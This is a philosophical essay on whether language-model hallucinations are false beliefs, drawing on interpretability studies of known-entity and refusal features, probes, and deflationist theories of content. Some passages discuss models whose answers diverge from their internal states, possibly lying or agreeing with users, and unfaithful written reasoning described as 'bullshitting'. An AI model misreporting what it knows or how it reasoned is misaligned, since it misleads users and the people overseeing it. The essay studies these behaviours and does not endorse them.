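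*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) seems to conflict with this finding. It reports directions in a model's internal states that separate correct from incorrect recall before the model answers, even among facts about the same person or thing. The two findings may be compatible. Associated hallucinations made up only 16% of LLaMA's wrong answers, so a detector can miss most of them and still do well overall. A detector that scored 0.6 on them and 0.9 on the rest would score about 0.85 overall. To find out whether a direction tracks truth, researchers would need to report its score on associated hallucinations separately.

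That share also depends on the questions. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers, Cheang and colleagues found that 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and only 1% were associated. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations made up nearly three in ten of the wrong answers. People probably ask chatbots about popular subjects, such as Obama, more often than about obscure ones, such as Brenda Johnston.

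These results make lie detectors harder to build, but they don't count against the idea that models have false beliefs. When a person is mistaken, nothing in their brain marks the mistake as false. If a model believed that Obama was born in Chicago, we would expect its internal state to look like the state behind a true answer, as Cheang and colleagues found. But we would expect the same if the model only had a strong association between the two names, so the similarity can't show that it has a belief.

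### A known name and an unknown answer

Some of a language model's internal states seem to concern its own knowledge. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Google's Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many simpler components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost only for known names, such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Others responded to unknown names, such as Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine".

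These components also affect the model's behavior. The chat version of the smaller Gemma sometimes refused to answer questions about unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened an unknown-name component, the model refused almost every time, and when they blocked that component, it refused much less often. Strengthening a known-name component made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

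Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how components of the model, called *features*, affect one another. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model to decline. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologizes and replies that it has no record of him. If the name is Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

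The mechanism can also fail when researchers haven't intervened. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

It is tempting to say that the model falsely represented Karpathy's name as familiar. But the name *was* familiar, and what the model lacked was an answer to this question. Whether the features misrepresented anything depends on which content we give them:

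| Assigned content | Jordan's sport | Batkin's sport, with the features switched on by researchers | A paper by Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *This name is familiar* | Accurate | Mistake | Accurate |
| *I know the answer to this question* | Accurate | Mistake | Mistake |

A realist might look to the model's training to decide between the two. Ferrando and colleagues found their components by studying the base model, before the training that teaches a chat model to decline questions. At that stage, a component that tracks whether the model has facts about a name could help it predict text. The later training seems to have given the component a second function, controlling whether the model answers. The first function suggests the content *this name is familiar*, and the second suggests *I know the answer*. The same sort of conflict arises with the rat that learned to run to pellets with no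 food value.

We can explain the false answer without settling this. Karpathy's name activated the known-answer features, which suppressed the can't-answer features, and the model produced a plausible title. Someone who knew only these steps could predict that suppressing the known-answer features would make the model refuse.

The choice of content may still help an engineer decide what to fix. If we say that the model misjudged how familiar the name was, the natural repair is to make it harder for names to count as familiar. The model would then refuse questions about Karpathy that it could answer. If we say that it treated familiarity with the name as knowledge of the answer, we would look for a signal that depends on the particular question, such as the directions in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*. Egan could give the same advice by saying that the features correlate more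 closely with the name than with whether an answer is available. So describing the fault as misrepresentation is convenient, but it doesn't seem to add information about the fault.

The causal description is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They also say they get satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. A realist could hope that content will explain some of the rest, but what is missing could just as well be more mechanism.

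### Beliefs and thermometers

In the 2025 book, Egan treats ordinary human beliefs in much the same way as these features. Orlandi describes Egan's analogy with temperature. When we say that a room is at 20 °C, we use the number to pick out a physical property by its place on a scale, without implying that the room contains the number 20. Similarly, when we say that Ann believes it is raining, we use the sentence "it is raining" to pick out a state of Ann that helps to cause her behaviour. We don't imply that there is a sentence in her head or that the state has some special relation to rain.

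Numbers work as a scale for temperature because their order matches a physical order. Heat flows from an object at 30 °C to one at 20 °C, from one at 20 °C to one at 10 °C, and from one at 30 °C to one at 10 °C. Egan says in reply to Chirimuuta that logical relations among sentences model the causal processes behind behaviour in a similar way. The sentences "it is raining" and "umbrellas keep people dry" imply that an umbrella would keep Ann dry, and the states we pick out with those sentences tend to cause Ann to take one.

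A deflationist also has reason to care about Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition. If a model's states don't interact in ways that match the logic of our sentences, the sentences are a poor scale for measuring them. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on facts of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. We could still say that such a model believes that A is B, but we could predict less from that description than we could if it were about a person.

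If human beliefs get their contents from a gloss, there is no reason in principle to deny that a language model can have beliefs too. Suppose we can use the sentence "Obama was born in Chicago" to predict a model's answers about his home state, his first school and the best airport for visiting his birthplace. A deflationist can then say that the model has this false belief, without finding any special relation between the model and Obama. The model also computed its usual function, and doing so didn't give the user the truth. These descriptions are compatible, because attributing the belief identifies a state that will lead to further failures, while the description of the computation explains how the model failed the user.

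Orlandi questions the analogy between ascribing beliefs and measuring temperature because we can choose freely between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it is unclear what the equivalent choice would be for beliefs. Language models strengthen this objection. If we say that a model *believes* Obama was born in Chicago, we can predict that it will say "Illinois" when asked for his birth state. We can't predict this if we say that it *associates* Obama with Chicago. The two descriptions are therefore not interchangeable like two temperature scales, and only one of them can be a good measure of the model's state.

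Orlandi also points out that we have to distinguish a belief that it is raining from a hope that it is. A similar distinction matters for chatbots, since a model that writes "Obama was born in Chicago" in an alternative-history novel hasn't shown that it believes this. Egan could say that a belief and a hope with the same content have different effects on behaviour. Orlandi's deeper complaint is that Egan needs to explain why the sentence "it is raining" picks out the state that makes Ann take an umbrella and not one that makes her laugh uncontrollably. A realist can answer that the state represents rain. Egan can mention what usually causes the state and what it leads Ann to do, but a realist may reply that these causes and effects are what make it a representation of rain.

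Calling something a belief also has the social use of holding people to the standards of rationality that Egan describes. Someone who learns that they are wrong about Obama is supposed to change their mind. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's stronger claim that a state counts as a belief only if its holder can revise it in response to evidence. They reply that a language model can learn from what a user tells it, though it doesn't retain what it learned in other conversations. A user's correction might therefore last only until the end of the chat, and the model would repeat its mistake about Obama and Chicago to the next user. In that respect, developers have more power than users to hold a model to a standard.

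Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about belief by a different route in *Deflating Deflationism*. Their "deflationists" deny that language models have minds at all, which isn't Egan's view. One argument for this denial is that a model only predicts the next token, so we don't need beliefs to explain what it writes. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this argument works only if the explanation without beliefs competes with the one that uses them, and is better. We don't usually think that explaining someone's behaviour in terms of neurons rules out explaining it in terms of beliefs. And "it predicts the next token" fits every possible output equally well, so we can't use it to work out which outputs to expect.

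That second point is a good objection to a slogan, but not to an explanation like Lindsey and colleagues', which correctly predicted when the model would refuse. A deflationist like Egan can therefore accept that belief talk is often the most informative description available, while expecting that a detailed causal account will eventually be more informative.

Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss the objection that models fail at tasks that anyone with the relevant understanding could do. People also fail in odd ways. After studying a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", many people confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. We conclude that they have a false memory or belief, not that they have no memories or beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this error with hallucinations in which a model presents a plausible association as fact.

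Grzankowski and colleagues defend only the modest view that we can attribute beliefs to models in an undemanding sense. An "F-belief", after Fodor, is an internal state that has a certain content and plays the causal role of a belief. It needn't involve consciousness or much else that comes with human belief. Grzankowski and colleagues regard F-beliefs as a real kind of mental state, whereas Egan would regard their content as a measure that we apply. But both would have to look at how consistent a particular model's answers are to decide whether it has the belief about Chicago.

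### Three models that say "Chicago"

Suppose three models give the same false answer, and researchers question them further:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Obama born? | Chicago | Chicago | Chicago |
| The same question in a new conversation | Chicago | Boston | Chicago |
| Which state was he born in? | Illinois | Texas | Hawaii |
| Birthplace that a probe finds in the model's internal state | Chicago | Nothing consistent | Honolulu |

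Model A is the strongest candidate for having a false belief, because its answers are consistent with one another and the belief lets us predict its later answers. An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows how one internal state can have this sort of effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas are active as it does so. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". If training had caused the same substitution in a model, we would expect it to get the governor of Dallas's state wrong as well.

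An associated hallucination isn't necessarily a belief of this kind. Cheang and colleagues tested whether an answer relied on what the model had learned about a name, not whether it agreed with the model's other answers. A model that associates Obama with Chicago might answer "Chicago" to one question about his birthplace and "Hawaii" to the next.

Developers could correct Model A's false belief through further training, or let the model consult a reliable source. In Kalai and colleagues' check, a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. This won't help Model A, because both answers will be "Chicago". Training the model to refuse probably won't help much either, given the 33% that Cheang and colleagues achieved with associated hallucinations.

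Model B is guessing. It has no state that we could usefully measure with the sentence "Obama was born in Chicago", so its answer is a failure of fit, not a false belief. Even a guess like this isn't completely random. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". The model had information that the next word should name a sport, but none about Batkin.

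Here the remedy is to get the model to answer "I don't know". The double check would catch Model B, and Cheang and colleagues' refusal training worked 82% of the time on unassociated hallucinations. Scoring rules that penalize wrong answers would also help, because they remove the reward for guessing. Teaching the model where Obama was born would fix this one answer, but the model would be just as likely to guess about the next person.

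Model C's output conflicts with its internal state. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) takes its title from the idea that a model's states can contain more of the truth than its answers do. If Model C relies on *Honolulu* when it answers other questions, it would be misleading to say that it falsely believes Obama was born in Chicago. It seems to have a true belief and to have said something else. More facts about Obama wouldn't help, since the model already has the right one. Its developers would need to find out what makes the answer differ from the state, such as a tendency to agree with users, and train against that.

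A probe's reading isn't enough to put a model in this group, because the probe may recover information that the model never uses, as with the Othello board. Researchers could test this by editing the model's internal state so that the probe reads "Boston". If the model then names Massachusetts as the birth state, it was using that internal state, and we have a reason to speak of belief. If its answer doesn't change, the "Honolulu" reading is evidence about the probe, not about what the model believes.

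Even if Model C does use the state, it needn't be lying, because lying involves trying to mislead someone. A person who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital can still blurt out "Sydney". Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in their second reply that Model C might be lying, but we would need evidence that it has the goal of misleading someone before concluding that it is.

### Bullshit

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater would reject much of this sorting. In their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, they use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. They argue that ChatGPT's designers built it to produce convincing text rather than to convey truths, so its outputs are bullshit even when true. They add that ChatGPT would need intentions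 to produce the worse kind of bullshit, which is meant to deceive people about what the speaker is trying to do.

The charge fits Model B well. The model could have answered "Boston" just as confidently as "Chicago", and nothing about Obama determined which answer it gave. The charge fits less well if the user asked for a best guess and the model presented its answer as one.

Whether the label "bullshit" fits every output depends on whether we can infer how a model works from what it was built to do. Herrmann and Levinstein think this inference is a mistake. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, not for believing truths, but keeping track of the truth often helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model might keep track of some truths because doing so helps it predict text or please raters. If Model A consistently relies on what it has learned about Obama, it is mistaken but not indifferent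 to the truth as Model B is. Model C might be a bullshitter or a liar, depending on why its answer differs from the internal state that a probe can read.

The word "bullshit" can also apply to a model's account of its own reasoning. Many models write out their steps before answering, but those steps may not be what produced the answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* quotes the researchers contrasting a faithful example from Claude 3.5 Haiku with one in which the model "is exhibiting 'bullshitting'" and another that shows motivated reasoning. A model might bullshit in this sense even if its final answer is correct.

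The features that Ferrando and Lindsey studied make complete indifference unlikely in chat models, because they help a model decline when it has nothing to recall. But if Cheang and colleagues are right, the model is sensitive only to whether it recalls something, not to whether it is true. Such a model resembles someone who repeats only what they remember hearing, without checking it. We might call that person gullible or careless, but they aren't making things up, and many of their mistakes would be false beliefs.
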